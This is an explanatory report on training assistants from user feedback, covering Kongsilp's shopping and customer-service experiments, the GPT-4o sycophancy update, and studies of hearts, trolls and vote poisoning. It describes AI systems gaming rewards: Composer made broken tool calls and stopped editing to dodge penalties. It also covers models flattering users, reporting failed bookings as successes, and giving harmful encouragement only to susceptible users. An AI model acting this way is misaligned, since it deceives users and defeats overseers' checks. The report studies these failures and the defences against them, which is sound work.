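The first of three versions learned from 45,514 reactions, most of them messages that Peng and colleagues had labelled. With the simple user, it averaged 39.7 on day 14, and four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59. But it mistook "Thank you so much for trying!" for full praise, an error the simple user never triggered.

For version 2, a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled about 111,000 reactions from public conversations and wrote 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcastic and politely unhappy replies. Kongsilp set the confidence threshold so that at most 3% of negative reactions would pass as approval. That limit didn't always hold for unfamiliar tasks. When he left booking and ordering tasks out of the training data, version 2 misclassified 8.1% of the negative reactions to those tasks as approval.

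He also made the simulated user more realistic. It now had a personality, and another language model worded its replies. If the shopping model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and said nothing the other 20%. The user praised an exactly right purchase only 40% of the time, so it often gave no useful feedback on a success.

Two of the five runs with version 2 reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one of these three, the model failed to buy the loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Version 2 gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence. Each collapsed run had accepted one to three such farewells on the first night.

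The first day is so risky because even a fairly low error rate can fill much of a small training set with failures. If the model buys nothing in 80% of its 30 tasks, it fails 24 times and the user gives up about 12 times. In a later test, version 2 mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, it would accept about two failures on the first day. The model makes only about six purchases that day, and many of those are imperfect or get no clear praise.

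Training then makes the model more likely to browse without buying, which leads to more polite farewells. Each step was also a separate training example, so a failed 15-step attempt had as much weight as five successful three-step attempts. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, weighting each attempt equally and waiting to train until five attempts had been accepted. Two of the five runs still collapsed.

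Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. Sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort don't count. On the same recorded reactions, version 3 misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

This test probably overstates how well version 3 works. Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing the collapses, and its labelling guide included a farewell almost identical to the one about the loafers. A larger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Qwen3-32B, following the same guide, mistook half of the politely unhappy replies for approval, even though it had written them.

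### When good examples are scarce

Version 3 worked well for two weeks in four of its five runs, which scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth run had collapsed after accepting one polite farewell on the first night.

The four surviving runs then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Only 2% to 10% of the attempts they had accepted were failures, so bad examples don't obviously explain the decline. But they accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for selection by the true outcome. Version 3 missed nearly nine out of ten of the model's good attempts because the user's approval was rarely clear enough.

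Kongsilp does not identify the cause of the fading, but he doubts that a shortage of examples alone explains it, because runs with version 1 had even fewer examples and kept their gains until day 14. This is weak evidence, though, because the runs with version 3 were also doing well on day 14, and nobody followed version 1 for 60 days.

Repetition may be part of the problem. The replay store holds about 40 to 50 shopping attempts. At 20 new attempts a day, each one leaves after two or three days, but at two a day, each stays for more than 20 days. At the slower rate, the model would train on the same few attempts about ten times as often.

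The preference pairs are another possible cause. Every rule that declined could produce pairs from retries, while the true outcome, which held steady, never did. The DPO reference model was also updated each day to that morning's model, so the loss for an old pair started again at 0.69 each night, and training could keep reinforcing a preference the model had already learned. Kongsilp acknowledges that retries and pairs may account for part of the gap, and he suggests limiting the true outcome to two examples a day to test the effect of scarcity. Running that test with and without preference pairs would help separate the effect of scarcity from that of the pairs.

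### When users can't check the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether a purchase was right, but real users often don't know whether the assistant has done what they asked. The tenant can see a wrong date in a note, but if her assistant wrongly says it has booked the engineer, she may thank it and discover the failure only when nobody comes.

Kongsilp tested this situation with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model changes flights, shop orders and phone plans. A program judges success from the final state of a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The models handled 30 airline and retail conversations a day for 30 days, with three runs in each condition, and took exams that also included telecom tasks, which they never practised. The experiment used no retries or preference pairs.

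The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, with version 3 reading the reactions:

| Acceptance rule and model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Accepted conversations that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome, 1.7 billion | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| Customer reactions, 1.7 billion | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| True outcome, 0.6 billion | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
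| Customer reactions, 0.6 billion | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

Four out of five conversations that version 3 accepted were failures in which the customer had thanked the model. In one, a customer wanted to cancel all upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer said in French that everything was perfect, and version 3 accepted the conversation with 99% confidence. Version 3 had interpreted the customer's reaction correctly, but the customer was wrong about the outcome, so getting better at interpreting reactions could not have prevented the error.

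In airline conversations recorded before training, version 3 found approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. This may be because the right answer to some airline tasks is a refusal. A customer who gets an improper refund is likely to be happier than one who is correctly refused.

The larger model's performance dropped more, with its overall exam score falling from 23% to 4% when it learned from customer reactions. The smaller model's airline and retail scores didn't change, and Kongsilp suggests this was because the model learned so little.

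Training only on true successes also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13% for the larger model and from 21% to 13% for the smaller one. About three quarters of the accepted conversations were about airlines, where the models succeeded most often, although retail had more than twice as many training tasks. The models were therefore trained mostly on what they already did best. Telecom scores fell in all six of these runs. The change in retail was small enough to be chance, and there were no untrained runs for comparison, so it is plausible but not firmly established that this training narrowed the models' skills. Replaying equal numbers of examples from each subject might prevent the narrowing, but Kongsilp didn't test this.

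### How much damage one failure does

To compare the acceptance rules, Kongsilp pooled the 97 shopping runs that had learned from at least one attempt in their first 14 days. Runs with more failures among their accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two orders are exactly opposite. Excluding the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

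Part of this correlation is circular. Accepted failures can make a model stop buying, but a model that has stopped buying produces only failures, so the rule can then accept only failures. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between the rules. Among the self-judging runs, where 17% to 47% of accepted attempts were failures, the correlation between that share and the final score was weak.

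The first night is a better comparison because all the models still had about the same skill. Kongsilp looked at the 20 runs in which one of the three versions read the user's reactions. Seven accepted at least one failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. If the six collapses had been spread at random over the 20 runs, all six would have fallen among those seven about once in 5,500 times.

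Low skill can't have caused the difference here, but the runs differed in other ways, including the version and the simulated user. A direct test would take a set of identical runs and add one failed attempt to the first night's training data in half of them. The result also depends on how little the models had learned by then. These runs accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training data. The same failure might do little harm among hundreds of good examples.

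More general reasons for caution are that all the users were simulated and that Kongsilp designed the shopper himself. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and a larger model might evaluate its own output better. Most importantly, a shopping model can lose nearly all of its score by forgetting how to finish a purchase. An assistant that writes letters doesn't depend on a single step in this way, so its decline would probably be more gradual and harder to notice.

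### Preferences that accumulated instead

Kleine Buening and colleagues got a much more encouraging result when they tested SDPO on Qwen3-8B, which retained all three of a simulated user's preferences. The user disliked emojis, filler praise, and long answers with heavy formatting, and the researchers introduced one of these preferences every 500 interactions. At 30 exchanges a day, the test's 1,500 interactions would be 50 days of use.

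The user could see everything that mattered, emojis and long lists, in the answer itself. It also commented on each answer's style and had no reason to hide its dissatisfaction. Kongsilp's shopper was often silent or polite, and his customer-service users couldn't see the result.

The amount of training also differed greatly. Kongsilp's models could receive up to 40 updates in one night, or 2,000 in 50 days, many of them on replayed examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues used 1,500 interactions in batches of 32, which comes to about 47 updates, so they may have stopped before any slow decline became visible.

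Finally, the two experiments measured different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge only which answer better matched the user's preference, regardless of accuracy, while Kongsilp's exams tested whether the model had done the task.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested whether repeated training makes a model comply with more unsafe requests, a side effect that neither experiment had measured. They used a similar training method with Qwen3-14B and 20 harmful requests, all of which the model refused or answered safely at first. A simulated user praised these responses, and the model was repeatedly trained on its own answers. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, the share it complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In a variant where the model wrote its answers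 with the user's comment already in the prompt, compliance reached 64%.

The praise was deserved, so a better acceptance rule wouldn't have helped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where a refusal usually begins, and that repeated training amplifies the change. When they replaced the user's comments with the word "Excellent", larger models changed more than smaller ones.

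Their figures are close to a worst case, because they come from the stage of training at which the model was most harmful, excluding stages at which it produced nonsense. In preliminary tests, randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause the problem, though a deliberate search found some that did. The tenant's letters are more like the random requests. But a shared model also receives harmful requests, and mixing random harmless requests into the training data didn't prevent the effect.

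### MemoryBench

A system can also learn from feedback over time by storing it as text. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 11 public datasets of legal, academic and general tasks. A language model played the user and commented on the systems' answers to the training tasks. The systems stored these conversations and then attempted new tasks.

None of the three specialised memory systems consistently beat a simple search through the stored conversations. On legal tasks, the combined score was 0.46 without memory, 0.50 with the best simple search, and between 0.43 and 0.47 with the specialised systems. For short requests that needed long answers, the model did best with no memory. When Ai and colleagues added the feedback in batches of 100 conversations, the scores fluctuated considerably instead of rising steadily, especially on academic and legal tasks.

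They also checked whether feedback improved a second answer to the same question. On three sets of writing tasks, average scores started between 5.3 and 5.9 out of 10 and rose to about 6.8. But without any feedback, the same model scored between 6.7 and 7.1 on test questions from those sets in the main experiment. The apparent gain may therefore come partly from a difference in how the two experiments produced or graded the first answers.

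Ai and colleagues changed the model's weights in only one of their tests, in which they trained LoRA adapters on first answers that the simulated user had liked or copied. Legal scores rose from 0.46 to 0.48, and academic scores barely changed.

These likes were far more reliable than the thanks in Kongsilp's customer-service test, because the simulated user's ratings drew on the correct answer or the grading criteria. Under the probabilities Ai and colleagues give for most of their datasets, only about 0.4% of likes would go to answers rated 6 or lower out of 10, whereas 80% of the accepted conversations in the customer-service runs were failures. Ai and colleagues also trained each adapter only once, so no adapter was trained on answers that an earlier update had made worse.

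## Flattery, gamed rewards and malicious feedback

Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the model even when it had failed in ways they couldn't see. Feedback can also teach the wrong behaviour when nothing is hidden from users. Some users sincerely like answers that are bad for them, and training on their approval produces flattery. Sometimes the way the system scores users' reactions lets a model earn more reward without doing better work. Other users deliberately give false feedback.

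### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If the tenant had written that she was furious about the boiler and would stop paying rent, a model like this might have praised her decision. She could have given the reply a thumbs-up that evening and received an eviction notice two months later.

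OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and each has its own weight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes users' ratings as a routine part of training and blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that this update introduced a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Ratings may have influenced earlier models in some other way, but neither account explains how.

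A small change in the weights on quality and approval can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply to the tenant scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is quality plus w times approval, the flattering reply has the higher total when w exceeds 0.5.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change, including the use of ratings, had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

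The automated tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy because the A/B test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and so relied on much the same approval that the model had learned to win.

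By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI doesn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

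Flattery is hard to spot in the ratings because it raises them. A better sign is ratings that rise while independent judgements of the answers stay flat or fall. Another is a model that agrees with each of two people who hold opposite views.

### Treating susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme form of the problem five months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from users played by other language models. Some of these users described a temptation, such as theft or drug use, and liked replies that encouraged it. Others wanted to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. A third group asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and a fourth wanted agreement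 with their politics.

Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the thefts and reporting failed bookings as successful. The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. When the researchers gave it two nearly identical users who differed in how easily others could influence them, it gave one harmful advice and the other sound advice.

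Training on average reward can teach a model harmful behavior even if only 2% of users reward it, because the model can learn to answer those users differently from everyone else. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to susceptible users raises the average by 0.02.

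This also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no example. Standard tests are even less likely to reveal it, since their questions rarely describe the person asking. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before. The model's written reasoning was no safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

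Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data, although it did improve the model's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, it led the model to stop lying about the booking and start talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter was less likely to catch this behavior.

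All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real users reward harmful answers. The GPT-4o update showed a milder form of the same incentive with real users, though OpenAI didn't report whether the model treated some people worse than others. In a later experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models became more likely to comply with unsafe requests even when the praise was deserved, which complicates the explanation.

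### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested training on approval with real users, using the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so at 30 exchanges a day the tenant would give one about once a month.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. This makes its predicted probabilities far too high, with a prediction of 50% corresponding to a real chance of about 0.9%. The scores can still rank replies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts.

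None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, however. A measure can predict approval well until a model starts training on it. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in each, and tested them on at least a million prompts apiece:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
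|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction nevertheless says the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which fits poorly with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

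People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. As a result, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This trick probably explains little of the 28% gain. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of replies should raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Other ways of closing a conversation may have contributed, but the most noticeable change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where Williams and colleagues' findings would be most worrying. Han and colleagues counted hearts and didn't examine whether users were better off.

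The reward model also tended to score justified refusals low, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. They suggest stopping the goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness. With a weighted sum, a high enough score for hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer.

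### How a coding model avoided penalties

Developers have practical reasons to reject bad code, so flattery should have less effect on their behaviour. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on that behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error.

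Because each cycle takes about five hours, Composer learns mostly from reactions to its current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer still learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

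Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call counts as 0 because the system discards the example. The model can learn to make broken calls without planning to, because each penalty for an honest failure makes the alternatives a little more likely, including a broken call, and broken calls are never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so they now score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

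The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and Composer's rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

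The acceptance rate can hide this kind of failure. If Composer makes 100 edits and users keep 80, the rate is 80%. If it then avoids the 20 riskiest edits, 10 of which users would have kept, the rate rises to 87.5% (70 of 80), but users get 10 fewer useful edits. The number of edits has to appear beside the acceptance rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is true of faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and the flawed code counts as a success until then.

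The broken tool calls also show that a filter that drops failures can teach a model to fail in whatever way the filter drops. Suppose the tenant's phone trains only on exchanges with a clear verdict. If the assistant gives a wrong date, she complains and training penalises the answer. If it writes "early next month", she may add the date herself without comment, and the phone discards the exchange without penalising the answer. Training could therefore make the assistant vaguer. Williams and colleagues' booking filter failed in a similar way because it removed the obvious lies but left the subtler steering in the data.

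The phone should therefore record why it discards each exchange and check whether any reason becomes more common after an update. It should also ask the user about a few randomly chosen discarded exchanges. At WildChat's rate, about 656 of 800 follow-up messages would contain no clear feedback, and asking about one in 50 of them would take only about 13 questions.

### What Tay did and didn't learn

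Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours, after it had posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. The company explained that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, *Fortune*, 2016). Tay has since become the standard example of users corrupting a chatbot by teaching it.

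The evidence that Tay learned its offensive messages from users is incomplete. Users got Tay to post many of them by asking it to repeat a phrase, which requires no learning. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Repetition can't account for the offensive replies Tay gave to ordinary questions, but those could have come from recent conversations or from its original training data. The case shows that a group of hostile users can find a public chatbot's weaknesses within hours, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model trains on their feedback.

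### Separating helpers from trolls

*BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives much better evidence from Meta's later public chatbot, a 175-billion-parameter model meant to improve through use. The developers trained the model in large batches instead of after every conversation, which gave them time to remove harmful data first.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first months after launch. They classed 26% of them as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. A small trial before the launch had attracted far fewer hostile users, so a quiet trial is a poor guide to what will happen after press coverage.

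Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to recognise users who give malicious feedback. They simulated people who label messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The test used only 200 labels, about ten per user.

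The methods start by dividing the data into parts. For each part, a classifier learns from the others and predicts the labels that it hasn't seen. A label that contradicts the prediction is suspicious. One method removes suspicious labels, another removes every label from users with too many suspicious ones, and a third does both. A fourth gives each label a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

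Here f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. Suppose two users give the same doubtful label, with f = 0.4, but g is 0.9 for the first user and 0.3 for the second. With α = 0.5, their scores are 0.65 and 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first user's label and removes the second's.

The table shows the error rate of a classifier trained on the remaining labels, where 50% is no better than guessing:

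| Method | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who mark only disguised abuse, always as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

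Looking at a user's whole record helps, provided the system can also keep that user's good labels. Against standard trolls, removing all of a user's labels does worse than removing individual labels, because even these trolls are right 20% of the time. Every method fails against the last kind of troll, who submits abuse that contains no obvious bad words. The data has no correctly labelled examples of such abuse for the classifier to learn from. In this case, removing suspicious labels caught only 12% of the bad ones, and 71% of the labels removed were honest.

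Ju and colleagues also applied the trust score to 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real users. The score identified poor messages more accurately than a method that judged each message separately. This supports the general approach, but the test concerned the quality of users' messages, not the honesty of their votes.

The distinction matters because rude people can still vote honestly. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of several thousand chatbot messages. In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers rated 80.9% of the messages users had liked as good, compared with 35.6% of those users had disliked as off topic, so the votes were still informative. Dislikes were less reliable than likes in every type of conversation. If we weight the reasons for disliking a message by how often users chose them, the crowdworkers rated about 49% of all disliked messages as good.

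A reward model trained on 94,428 user votes classified messages correctly 80.7% of the time. Removing votes from users who often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8%, and combining them with the cleaned votes gave 89.2%. The smaller set of careful labels improved accuracy much more than cleaning the votes did.

The researchers then used the reward model to label the chatbot's old messages as good or bad. They trained the chatbot to imitate the good ones and trained it on the bad ones with Cringe loss, which makes each bad token less likely relative to one the model might have used instead. They discarded examples labeled good if they came from users who had produced unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% before. The researchers did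 not test a version without the user filter, so its contribution is unknown.

Deleting everything the trolls wrote would have removed the examples that taught the chatbot how to answer them. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter version, training on the reward model's labels didn't make the chatbot safer, and its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then paired hostile conversations with a polite suggestion to change the subject. They also marked the same suggestion as wrong in ordinary conversations, so that the chatbot wouldn't change the subject all the time. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, with little loss of quality elsewhere.

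### A few hundred votes

Trolls like these are easy to notice, but an attacker who wants to plant a particular false belief has good reason to be polite. Hillel and colleagues studied such an attacker, who gets a model to produce a false claim and then votes for it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 ratings, including 200 from the attacker. When the models later had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, they chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before.

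Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

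The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In most of these tests, it reverted to what it had learned before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the planted claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The effects were also smaller with DPO than with KTO, at 11% for choices between statements and 5% for written answers.

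The experiments used small open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Still, they found that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, so a company can't assume that votes from millions of honest users will outweigh those from one determined attacker.

### What the defences cost honest users

Ju and colleagues measured how well trust scores and removal work. Neither they nor Hillel and colleagues tested limiting votes per user or requiring several users to agree, so the comparison below rests partly on reasoning about how those rules would work.

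| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness | Honest feedback it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per user | One account with many votes | Many accounts | Reports from unusually active users |
| Agreement across users | Isolated false claims | Coordinated groups | Corrections from small groups |
| Trust scores | Users who are often wrong | Patient attackers with good records | Users who often disagree with the majority |
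| Screening before training | Obvious abuse and known falsehoods | Plausible claims and subtle manipulation | Unfamiliar language or facts that look like errors |

The limit on votes per user should be a fixed number, because a limit set as a share of all votes would let an attacker cast more votes as the service grows. Someone who has 30 exchanges a day and rates 0.6% of them casts about five votes a month. A limit of ten a month would rarely affect them, while an attacker would need ten accounts to cast 100 votes. The limit would, however, restrict people with many genuine problems to report, such as a blind user whose assistant keeps describing images badly.

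Small groups have more difficulty reaching agreement. Suppose ten of a service's million daily exchanges are in a rare language. If speakers of that language rated exchanges at the same rate, they would need about 11 months to cast 20 votes, and the votes would probably concern different mistakes. An organised group, however, could cast 20 matching votes in an afternoon.

Trust scores have a less obvious bias, because they treat disagreement with the majority as evidence of bad faith. If most users write the month first, a classifier trained on their feedback will flag the tenant's corrections as suspicious. If six of her ten ratings concern dates, a rule that excludes users with more than half their ratings in doubt will also delete her four uncontroversial ones. Experts face the same problem when they correct only widespread errors. Ju and colleagues' test doesn't measure this problem,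 since every message in it had one right label and helpers always gave it. Even so, 46% of the labels that the best method against standard trolls removed were honest.

Setting suspicious feedback aside would be safer than deleting it. A reviewer could then restore the tenant's corrections and store them with her country, so that they apply only there. But the reviewer must be paid, and a stranger may end up reading her conversations. Automatic screening is cheaper, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that it catches open encouragement of theft more reliably than a gentle attempt to talk someone out of a trip.

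### Why a private adapter limits the damage

A false claim that one person plants in a shared model can reach millions of others, who have no way of knowing where it came from. An outsider could corrupt the tenant's private adapter only by using her phone or tricking her into giving false feedback, and would affect only her assistant. Deleting the adapter would remove the damage. She also doesn't need a trust score to protect her from strangers' votes, so her unusual but correct preferences are safe from the majority.

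The separation holds only while nothing from the phone reaches a shared system. If the company trains its main model on her exchanges, or uses them to train a network that generates adapters for other people, false feedback can spread again.

A private adapter doesn't protect against flattery either. Williams and colleagues expect adapters for individual users to make targeted manipulation worse, because training can fit one person's weaknesses more closely. If the tenant rewards the assistant whenever it takes her side against the landlord, no other user's ratings will correct it. The company won't see the change in its averages, and she may think her assistant is getting better.

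## Testing an update and undoing it

A private adapter can get worse without anyone noticing, while a bad update to a shared model can reach everyone at once. In both cases, the new version should replace the old one only after passing some tests, and the old one should stay available. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the adapter now in use, and record which examples went into it.
2. Test the new adapter on corrections it hasn't trained on, on older skills and on safety behaviour.
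3. Release it to a few users or, on a single device, for a trial period.
4. Watch a short list of signals chosen in advance.
5. Restore the old adapter if a signal crosses a preset limit.

Developers have to set the limits before the trial, because one bad sign is easy to dismiss when everything else looks good. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

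### Keeping a way back

At about 6.2 megabytes each, 30 nightly adapters would take up less than 190 megabytes on a phone. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which concerns a 4-billion-parameter model trained partly on tasks it sets itself, describes a record for each release that lists the adapter, its parent, the training data and settings, and the results of every test. The program never overwrites a release. A label points to the version in use, and undoing an update means moving the label back to the parent.

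If each adapter continues from the one before, however, going back to an earlier one also loses the good corrections learned since, as it does when a user deletes an exchange. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system where a large model manages the fine-tuning of small ones, avoids this problem by starting every round from the original model. Each new version depends only on its own dataset, so deleting a bad example and training again removes its effect. But retraining also requires the good examples, so the phone would need to keep an archive of old corrections in addition to its buffer.

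### What to test

Suppose the tenant has corrected the dates in 15 notes. The phone could train on ten and keep five for testing. But if the five are near-copies of the ten, the adapter may score well only because it has memorised the ten. *The Frontier Must Grow* therefore counts each family of related test items only once. Atreja and colleagues test on logged failures and also build training examples from corrected failures, so the test and training sets need to be carefully separated.

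The old and new adapters should answer the same requests. Requests that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide between them. If n requests remain and the new adapter wins w of them, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, for i from w to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses this sign test and requires P to be at most 0.05. Nine wins out of ten pass, with P = 0.011, but eight out of ten fail, with P = 0.055. With only five test notes, the new adapter would have to get all five right and the old one all five wrong (P = 0.031).

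The second test checks for damage to older skills. *The Frontier Must Grow* allows accuracy on the test set of any earlier release to fall by at most five percentage points, and counts a check that nobody ran as a failure. Atreja and colleagues allow about two new errors on requests that the old model answered correctly. They prefer a fixed number because a percentage would let more errors through as the test set grew. On seven sets of synthetic logs with increasing noise, their system improved the model or left it no worse, while simply retraining on everything lowered scores by up to 43 points.

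A limit on each update can miss a slow decline. In Kongsilp's shopping experiment, the four runs that survived with the strictest reader of reactions lost about 16 points between day 14 and day 30, or about one point a night. A five-point limit could have passed all of those adapters if it compared each one only with the previous night's. The phone should also compare each new adapter with the best earlier one and with the original model.

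Small tests are also noisy. In Kongsilp's customer-service exams, one airline task was worth five points, and he treats changes of less than about ten points as noise. The phone can reduce the noise by using the same requests every time and checking the answers that changed.

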